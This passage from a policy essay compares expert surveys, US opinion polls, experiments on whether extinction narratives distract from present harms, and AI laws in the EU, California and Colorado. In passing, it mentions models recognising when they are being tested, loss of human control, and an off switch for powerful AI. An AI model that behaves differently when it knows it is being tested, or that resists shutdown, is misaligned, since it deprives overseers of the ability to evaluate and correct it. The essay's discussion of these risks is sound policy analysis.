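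A government could make the access rule less dependent on any one forecast. For example, it could require developers to give hospitals, power companies and other defenders a new model 90 days before general release, and then let the limit expire. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. If AI is a normal technology, a 90-day limit would do little lasting damage to competition. If open models are only months behind, defenders would get some of those months to fix their systems. But someone who expects superintelligence soon would consider 90 days far too short and want the limit to stay.

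## What do experts from different communities support?

The lists of shared measures mostly record what small groups of authors favour. A survey can show whether other experts agree, but its results depend on who chose the measures, who answered, and what they had to judge.

### A survey of 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts about 27 duties that a government could place on developers of the largest general-purpose models. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute. The team invited 303 people, chosen for influential papers, leading roles or recommendations from colleagues, and 76 completed the survey. Of these, 29 worked on AI safety, 14 on discrimination and bias, 13 on democratic processes, 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 8 on critical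 infrastructure.

Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. They had to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw them. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

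For each of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, the table gives the share of experts who agreed in the risk area with the least agreement and in the one with the most.

| Measure | Lowest area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
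| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% | 83% |
| Internal risk management, such as board risk committees | 59% | 79% |
| Limits on risk that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of dangerous requests and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Uuk and colleagues single out the first three because over 60% of experts agreed in every risk area and over 40% included them in their ten. By the published figures, whistleblower protections and outside assessment of testing also meet both thresholds. The 40% threshold is low, since someone picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time. Almost two thirds of respondents chose third-party audits, which is far above that rate.

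These results support several entries on the shared lists, including incident tracking and audits. The respondents also had a higher opinion of audits than the experts Romanosky and colleagues consulted, perhaps partly because the survey told them to assume a competent regulator. Several of the 76 respondents doubted that such conditions would hold, so the percentages reflect how they judged the measures under full compliance more than what they expected a real law to do.

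### Some measures suit some risks

The experts' written comments explain why agreement varied between risk areas. They thought some measures would mainly help with one kind of risk:

- *Weapons and infrastructure:* checking customers' identities, restricting what models can do by themselves, filtering dangerous content, and rehearsing emergencies.
- *Bias and discrimination:* curating training data, training models to avoid harmful answers, and giving vetted researchers access, which could let minority groups test a model without spending much money.

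If the experts are right, many of these measures are close to independent. Even incident reporting, the highest-rated measure, drew some doubts about how well it would address bias and damage to democracy. One expert thought it would work better for discrete harms than cumulative ones. That is a serious limitation for discrimination, because a single refused loan seldom looks like an incident until someone compares thousands of decisions.

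Opinions on audits were more mixed. Some experts thought audits were most useful for well-defined risks, such as bias and CBRN, but others doubted that auditors could reliably find bias in a model. Uuk and colleagues summarised about 120 pages of comments, with some help from a language model, and mostly attributed views to "several" or "multiple" experts. Their summary is therefore better evidence of why experts hold a view than of how many hold it.

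### Measures missing from the list

Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group in California, rated a longer list of 37 measures. They gave some of their lowest ratings to identifiers for AI-generated content and restrictions on deepfakes. One participant objected that bad actors could use open-source tools instead.

Neither measure is among the final 27, so the specialists in bias and democratic processes never rated watermarking, which both sides of the pause-letter dispute had wanted. Liability, one of the most common entries on the shared lists, is also missing. When Uuk and colleagues invited further ideas, some respondents proposed liability, along with fines, reparations for victims and bias tests with metrics fixed in advance.

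The survey also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which excludes ordinary hiring software. Someone most concerned about such software could agree with every popular measure in the survey and still think the survey left out the main problem.

### How a pooled percentage can hide a split

The agreement figures combine answers from all 76 respondents, whatever their field. "Agreement on bias" is therefore the share of all respondents, including specialists in weapons or power grids, who thought a measure would reduce bias.

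If all 14 specialists in bias had rejected a measure and the other 62 respondents had endorsed it, overall agreement would still have been 82%. Only very high agreement rules out this kind of split. At 91%, about seven people did not agree, so at least half of the bias specialists must have agreed.

Uuk and colleagues break down experts' top-ten choices by field and report particularly strong consensus across fields on audits, incident reports and risk assessments before release. This is the best evidence so far that specialists in different harms favour some of the same measures. But the groups were small, and a person's top ten can include measures they merely consider sensible as well as their favourites.

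Uuk and colleagues also warn that a high rating isn't an endorsement. An expert can believe that a measure would reduce a risk but oppose the measure because it costs too much or invades people's privacy, or support it but want a legislature to pass other laws first.

### An earlier survey of one community

An older survey shows the problem more clearly. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked leading experts on the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence about 50 practices for AI laboratories. On average, the experts agreed with all of them. Schuett and colleagues call this agreement "a feature, not a bug", and the survey did identify many practices that laboratories could adopt without objections from this group.

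But respondents could support all 50 proposals without having to say which they would give up. The survey also sampled specialists in advanced AI, so it couldn't show whether people who study discrimination or surveillance would agree with them.

Responses on identity checks suggest that support may depend on which experts are surveyed. In the 2023 survey, nobody disagreed that laboratories should screen their customers. In the 2024 survey, which covered a wider range of fields, the same practice scored relatively low, and 9% of respondents called it infeasible, the highest share for any measure. Some worried about privacy and about excluding certain groups of users, objections one would expect from people who work on present harms. The two surveys asked different questions, though, so the change in sample may not fully explain the difference.

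### Newer surveys say more about risks than measures

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover more people but are less specific about policy. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 1,013 US experts in the second half of 2024, drawn from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, a share close to the public's, and 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions.

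Someone who wants more regulation may have in mind a ban on biased hiring software or a licence for frontier models. An overall figure can also hide differences between groups of experts. In the survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. McClain and colleagues did not weight the answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the whole population of AI experts, so the results describe only those who replied.

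Foreign policy and security specialists are also dissatisfied with the present situation, though people who agree on that can still want incompatible remedies. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that foreign policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI capabilities that could be coming. Tkeshelashvili (2026) surveyed national security professionals for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Most of them thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

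*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of experts' priorities. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

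The experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave one estimate for a world with no new AI-specific safeguards and another for a world where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21% without the safeguards and 12% with them. Five risks, which include some concerns of advocates of each agenda, remained above 10% even with the safeguards: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

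Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards vague, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall in the estimates therefore suggests that experts think policy can help, but doesn't show which policies they think would help. Saeri and colleagues call for a separate Delphi study to find out which safeguards would work.

Their results do show that priorities vary widely. When the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Picking at random would have given each risk 12.5%. If no risk is a top concern for even a third of experts, broad approval of a measure probably doesn't mean that most of them would put it first.

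### Safety and ethics researchers answer the same questions

The closest comparison of the two research communities is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. It recruited them mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which attracts both communities. The questions were about research methods, particularly when researchers should study people directly instead of relying on automated tests or simulations.

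Bo and colleagues grouped participants by discipline and did not ask them to choose between "safety" and "ethics". Participants included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 governance researchers and 10 people in normative work such as philosophy. They rated four scenarios, including human extinction and biased decisions, and the disciplines largely agreed on how serious each was. Governance researchers thought the scenarios were more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did.

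Sociotechnical and technical researchers differed more about evidence. When a risk was both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers clearly preferred studies with people to automated methods. Technical researchers' preference was a little over half as strong, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. The difference over evidence could cause trouble for a shared policy, because two researchers might both support mandatory testing, but one would accept a benchmark score while the other wanted evidence from people who had used the system.

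People at a conference on safe and ethical AI may be unusually willing to work with the other community, so the agreement on severity might not hold among other experts. One interviewee thought safety still dominated the event because safety groups "have money and presence".

### A consensus without a sample

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities came out of a meeting in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries included academics, campaigners, officials from government safety institutes and employees of leading AI developers. They negotiated a common text instead of answering a survey, so there is no response rate or measure of how strongly each contributor supports each item.

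The priorities cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. Contributors want research on keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data and on removing models' ability to make fake nude images. They also want tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests, which matters for detecting a loss of human control. They gave societal resilience more prominence than in the first version, from 2025, arguing that growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

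The text is presented as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. That probably made agreement easier, because shared research often puts a company or country at little disadvantage to its rivals, whereas a law might force it to delay a product. On child safety, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. Agreement that researchers should study a problem doesn't show who would support making the solution compulsory.

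### A survey that would test agreement

No published survey appears to have asked large samples from both communities about the same list of measures and compared their rankings. Uuk and colleagues came closest. A better survey would also ask about specific measures, but would differ from theirs in three ways.

Researchers from both communities would first agree on the survey's list of measures, so that it included liability and deepfake laws as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. The description of each measure would include who must do what and the alternative to compare it with. Half the respondents could assume a competent regulator, and the other half the regulators that exist now.

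Respondents would then rank the measures as well as rate them. In the invented example below, both groups give the same effectiveness ratings but have very different priorities.

| Measure | Each group rates it effective | Present-harms group puts it first | Catastrophic-risk group puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits of hiring software | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Incident reporting | 90% | 20% | 20% |
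| Tests for weapons knowledge | 80% | 10% | 70% |

Incident reporting has the highest rating, but only a fifth of each group would put it first. If the groups are equal in size, pooling them gives the other two measures 40% each and hides which group chose which. A complete ranking would also show whether most people put incident reporting second or last. If most put it second, it would be a promising compromise.

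Finally, both groups would need to be large enough to compare. With 29 safety specialists and 14 bias specialists, as in the 2024 survey, a gap of up to about 32 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, that gap falls to about 10 points. These calculations assume random samples, and a larger sample can't make up for the missing views of people who decline to answer. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 227 people declined, and industry experts made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who took part.

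Respondents should also say which set of harms they want policy to address first, because their job titles are a poor guide to this. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area. The 272 experts in the Delphi study claimed expertise in an average of about eight of the 24 risks, and 100 of them included discrimination.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar survey of AI experts in the United States and China, asking what the risks are and which methods are most promising for each. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but adds that the survey could reveal unexpected common ground within and between the two countries.

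## What does the public support, and do its worries about AI compete?

In polls, Americans support nearly every AI measure they are asked about, whether it addresses present harms or catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But respondents rated each aim separately and didn't have to rank them.

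### Support for named measures

Two surveys asked about specific measures and broke down the answers by party. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, covers 2,509 adults surveyed in February. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June. The institute campaigns for rules on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result. Both surveys used online panels that people choose to join.

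The second column below is a rough judgment based on each measure's wording, and doesn't show that the measure would work.

| Measure | Mainly aimed at | Pollster | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on all publicly distributed deepfakes | Present harms | Program for Public Consultation | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | Present harms | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 83% | 85% |
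| A government test for new AI that decides on loans, hiring or insurance claims | Present harms | Program for Public Consultation | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | Present harms | Program for Public Consultation | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | Catastrophic risk | AI Policy Institute | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| A treaty to regulate large-scale AI | Catastrophic risk | Program for Public Consultation | 77% | 82% | 78% |
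| Compulsory safety tests before release | Catastrophic risk | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| National-security tests of the most capable models | Catastrophic risk | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The present-harms measures look slightly more popular, but much of the gap comes from differences in the answer choices. The AI Policy Institute counted people who weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the Maryland survey chose "favor" or "oppose". Excluding likely voters who weren't sure raises support for compulsory safety tests from 71% to 85%, and for national-security tests from 59% to 72%. These polls therefore give little reason to think the public prefers one agenda's measures to the other's.

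Democrats and Republicans differ more on general questions than on most of these measures. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the parties differed most on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. In the Maryland survey, support for the treaty was lowest among independents, at 63%.

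Other pollsters report similar levels of support. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

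Preemption is much less popular. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit.

### Agreement that costs nothing

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, a tendency called agreement bias. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, between 82% and 86% agreed with each. When it asked them to support or oppose individual proposals for testing or review, support ranged from 59% to 71%. The questions differed in content as well as format, so agreement bias may explain only part of the gap.

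The off switch is also hard to oppose because the question didn't specify how it would work. It could mean anything from revoking customers' access to a model to cutting a data centre's power. A voter who wants an off switch may still object to the version a legislator proposes.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can also raise support. In Verasight's published results, everyone either supported independent review (89%) or opposed it (11%). But when the same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Some of them had presumably just given a firm answer about how the government should regulate such models.

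Most people don't know much about AI policy. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes public knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". People's answers can also change within months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early and mid-2026. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between the two interviews, their answers scored 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on whether to build data centres nearby.

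Those figures are a reason for caution about a single poll on a measure that most respondents have never heard of. They don't prove that people answered at random, though. Overall opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the two interviews, so many people had evidently changed their minds. Even the question of how often people used AI scored only 0.66.

### What happens when people hear the other side?

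If people supported these measures mainly out of ignorance, support should fall once they hear the arguments against them. For *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, giving them briefings and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from each side of the debate had checked that the briefings were balanced and the arguments were the strongest available.

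Support remained high after respondents read the material. 79% wanted government tests of AI that makes important decisions about people, 78% wanted audits, 80% wanted labels on deepfakes, and 74% wanted companies to give the government a summary of their training data. The shorter questions of February 2026 produced similar results, with 78% for tests, 74% for audits and 86% for labels. The two surveys were about six months apart and used different samples, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the results make it hard to argue that Americans favour these rules only because they haven't heard the objections.

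Several pollsters have instead asked about a tradeoff. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of US adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Among Democrats, 88% would keep the rules, as would 79% of Republicans. The question didn't specify a particular rule, and it combined safety with data security, so the answers don't distinguish support for one agenda from support for the other. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9% opposed it.

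Campaigners can highlight the figure that better supports their case. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, includes the 80% from Gallup's survey, but the heading gives a different result, that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The 80% figure is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback.

Slower development is a weak test, though, because many people would welcome it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). To these people, "even if it slows down AI development" may sound like a second benefit. A tougher question would include a personal burden, such as having to show a passport to use a chatbot or pay higher prices.

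More people dislike the prospect of losing ground to China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules to protecting America's lead. Even among Republicans, who were more opposed to regulation than other voters, more wanted it than opposed it.

### The alternative on offer

Support for a measure, like its class, depends on what the measure is compared with. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning data centres in their area. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included safety requirements, transparency rules and worker retraining, only 38% did. The ban was worded identically in both cases, so a campaigner could truthfully cite either figure as support for a ban.

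Polls on international rules show a similar difference. In the Maryland survey, 78% of Republicans favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Overall, 51% chose coordination and 49% independence, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. These are different questions, and a voter can favour a treaty in principle but value independence more. The forced choice is probably a better guide to how a treaty would fare once opponents campaigned against it.

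People can also back a measure while doubting that the government would carry it out well. In the Maryland survey, 80% of respondents supported a new federal AI agency. That same month, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web's account of a Pew survey. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, the Pew Research Center notes. Some supporters may hope a new agency would be more competent than existing ones, while others may prefer a weak regulator to none.

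### Which worry comes first?

Pollsters seldom list present harms and catastrophic risks together and ask people to choose between them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects in 13 areas, none of which was a catastrophic risk. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

The few direct comparisons conflict. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This question only partly separates the two agendas, because someone worried about "people using AI" might be thinking of fraud or of an engineered virus. An older survey described in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Policies Under the Microscope* gave voters a choice between regulation focused on "more dangerous but unknown threats" and on "weaker but known threats". Voters preferred the first by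 46% to 22%. Few people would choose to focus on threats the pollster has just called weaker, so this is poor evidence that the public puts catastrophes first.

Messages about everyday harms seem better at getting people to act than messages about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI. The paper suggests that campaigners worried about catastrophe should talk about everyday harms, in the hope of creating demand for broader rules. But someone who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may lose interest once it turns to security at frontier laboratories.

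AI as a whole may also be a low priority for the public. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A legislator may therefore lose few votes by ignoring an AI measure that has 80% support.

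Some studies make people give up one thing to get another. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had AI agents, each representing a simulated person, draft policy statements together. In all 1,000 trials, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. The team then had the agents divide a fixed budget, so that more money for one priority left less for the others, and the results varied more. In the version about privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data.

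The team later used the budget task with 746 real people, mainly to find out whether they thought AI agents represented them fairly. The easy agreement came from simulated people, so it only hints at how real people behave. The privacy budget also covers only measures against present harms, so the way someone divided it would not show how much they would spend on preventing a catastrophe.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses another method, a conjoint experiment. Respondents choose between pairs of proposals that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can work out how much each feature influences the choice. The proposals aim at either safety or innovation, rely on either governments or technology companies, and apply either nationally or internationally. Both proposals in a pair concern the same area, which is the workplace, policing or warfare. Researchers could use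 the same method to ask people to choose between a deepfake law and a test for weapons knowledge.

### Experiments on distraction

Critics of talk about AI catastrophe often say it distracts people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this is true of individuals. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

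Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

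The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the main ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P values account for this, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
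| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second experiment fell, and the drop narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Based on its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true change in the impact rating was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so any distraction would have been small.

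In every group of the third experiment, people also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone who took the question literally would surely rate human extinction as worse than biased decisions, so some participants may not have taken the existential scenarios seriously, or may have used the top of the scale for anything bad.

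The results are strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that people who start worrying about extinction immediately stop worrying about bias. They are weaker evidence about slower effects, because participants read five headlines once, and months of alarming coverage might affect people differently. The second experiment also measured support for AI policies, but the main article focuses on the ratings of harm. People can stay worried about bias and still become less willing to back a law against it.

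A much smaller experiment, a student project with 82 respondents, did ask about policy. It tested whether concerns about AI safety and AI bias compete for people's attention by asking some respondents about safety first and others about bias first. Thinking about safety first did not reduce people's concern about bias, their support for policies against it or their support for research funding, and the same was true in reverse. People who had considered safety first were more supportive of policies on bias.

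People who were more worried about safety also tended to be a little more worried about bias (a correlation of 0.28). With 82 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.47, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest distraction effect. The experiment is useful mainly because its results agree with the larger study's on a question closer to policy.

A longer and more vivid argument about extinction can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, assuming companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. The survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't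 show whether greater concern about extinction reduced concern about those harms.

### People with limited time and money

None of these experiments tested legislators, editors or funders. A survey participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a congressional committee that spends a hearing on one has less time for the other. Editors with one front page and foundations with fixed budgets face the same constraint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether the two concerns compete for funding and regulatory attention.

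News about one danger might use up the time institutions have for AI, or it might persuade a committee to hold more hearings on AI in general. Researchers could investigate this by counting hearings, articles and grants on each set of harms before and after May 2023, when prominent scientists and company leaders signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They would have to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which was released six months earlier and drew attention to both sets of harms.

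## What happened when such measures reached legislatures?

Legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed, blocked or rewritten enough AI bills to test some predictions about which class a measure belongs to, though a few of the laws did not last long enough to have effects.

### The EU AI Act covers both agendas in separate chapters

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act focused mainly on particular uses of AI. It proposed banning a few, such as social scoring by governments, and regulating "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and welfare decisions. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the EU scrambled to change the draft to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for such models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers.

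The Parliament approved the compromise by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. It added duties for developers of general-purpose models, the heaviest of which apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act is mostly a bundle of independent measures, although it looks synergistic as a whole. The rules on hiring software reduce present harms, and the rules on systemic risk mainly address catastrophes. Two provisions connect them. Developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models, which could help the maker of a hiring tool check it for bias. The legal definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights. This second connection is weak in practice,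 because the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 doesn't include discrimination among the four risks that developers must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The timetable shows that the chapters can take effect separately. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, because the technical standards weren't ready. Digital rights groups objected. Such a delay leaves job applicants without protection for longer but barely affects the work on catastrophic risk, so the high-risk rules are not synergistic.

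### California and Colorado both dropped "reasonable care"

US states have mostly addressed present harms and catastrophic risks in separate laws. The best-known attempts to address each were scaled back in similar ways.

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it as a threat to innovation, and some researchers feared it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Anthropic offered cautious support, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

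Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone used a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The second objection is close to a present-harms argument. The same month, he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills, including several on deepfakes.

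Wiener later introduced SB 53, which requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, KQED reports. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that SB 53 and similar bills from New York and Michigan shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

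Colorado's AI Act, SB 205, fared even worse and never took effect. Businesses objected to its cost, and the legislature delayed it. In December 2025 President Trump criticised it as "excessive State regulation" in an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge such laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 189.

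| | California, on catastrophic risk | Colorado, on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First version | SB 1047: reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, a means of shutdown, audits | SB 205: reasonable care to prevent discrimination, risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments |
| Fate | Vetoed, September 2024 | Replaced, May 2026 |
| Second version | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports | SB 189: notices, correction of personal data, human review |
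| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |

Both first versions required companies to take reasonable care, and neither second version does. Liability appears on five of the six lists of shared measures, yet it was one of the hardest things to get through a legislature, whichever harm it addressed. A measure with two sets of supporters won't necessarily pass easily, since it may also have two sets of opponents, or the same opponents may object to it on both grounds. Colorado's SB 189 still allows developers and businesses to be held liable under the state's existing discrimination law, and it voids contracts that make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

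### Did the predicted classes hold?

SB 53 should score (0, +), since it concerns only the most capable models and the worst outcomes. The zero for present harms has been accurate so far. The compliance plan Anthropic published before the law took effect covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A biased hiring tool would fall far below the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

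The benefit is less certain. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) observes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its practices in little detail, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The law may still help if better frameworks from other companies let outsiders see what those companies are doing, but a developer can evidently obey it without revealing much.

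Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It lets a state agency write some rules, which could in theory force companies to publish more. Illinois has gone further with a law requiring independent audits, but the developers will pay the auditors, and the law's standards are vague. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, which would move the score back towards zero.

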